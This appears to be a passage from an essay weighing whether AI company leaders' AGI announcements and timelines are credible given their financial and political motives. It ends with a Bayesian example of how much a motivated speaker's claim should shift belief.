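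Someone who sets a standard well before knowing who will meet it is less likely to have chosen it for convenience. In January 2025, about 20 months before Astra, Hassabis was already asking whether an AI could invent Go or come up with relativity. Huang left out his March definition when he declared AGI again in September. That gives more reason for suspicion, though it could also have been carelessness in a short post.

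Financial pressure could also explain why the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have given earlier dates than Hassabis. Both companies have depended on outside investors, who are more likely to fund something that seems close, while Google can fund Hassabis's research from advertising. When Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether independent AI companies could last until enough revenue came in, he said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, to about $10 billion in 2025, and that he didn't know whether this would continue.

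But cause and effect could run the other way, since people who believe AGI is near have more reason to start or join a company that builds it. Legg also fits the financial explanation poorly, because he works at Google and gave a date for minimal AGI about as early as Amodei's date for something much harder. The pattern is weak evidence anyway, because there are so few leaders to compare.

Leaders also have political motives. At Davos, Amodei used his short timeline to argue against selling advanced chips to China, and said he would prefer Hassabis's slower one to be right. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as the "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Both men could be sincere about the danger and still choose a date or phrase to get attention.

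A statement is less informative when the speaker has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, and that Huang would announce it 90% of the time if it had and 80% of the time if it hadn't. His announcement should raise their estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The same announcement should raise it to 90% if it came from a speaker who would make it 90% of the time if it were true but only 10% of the time if it were false.
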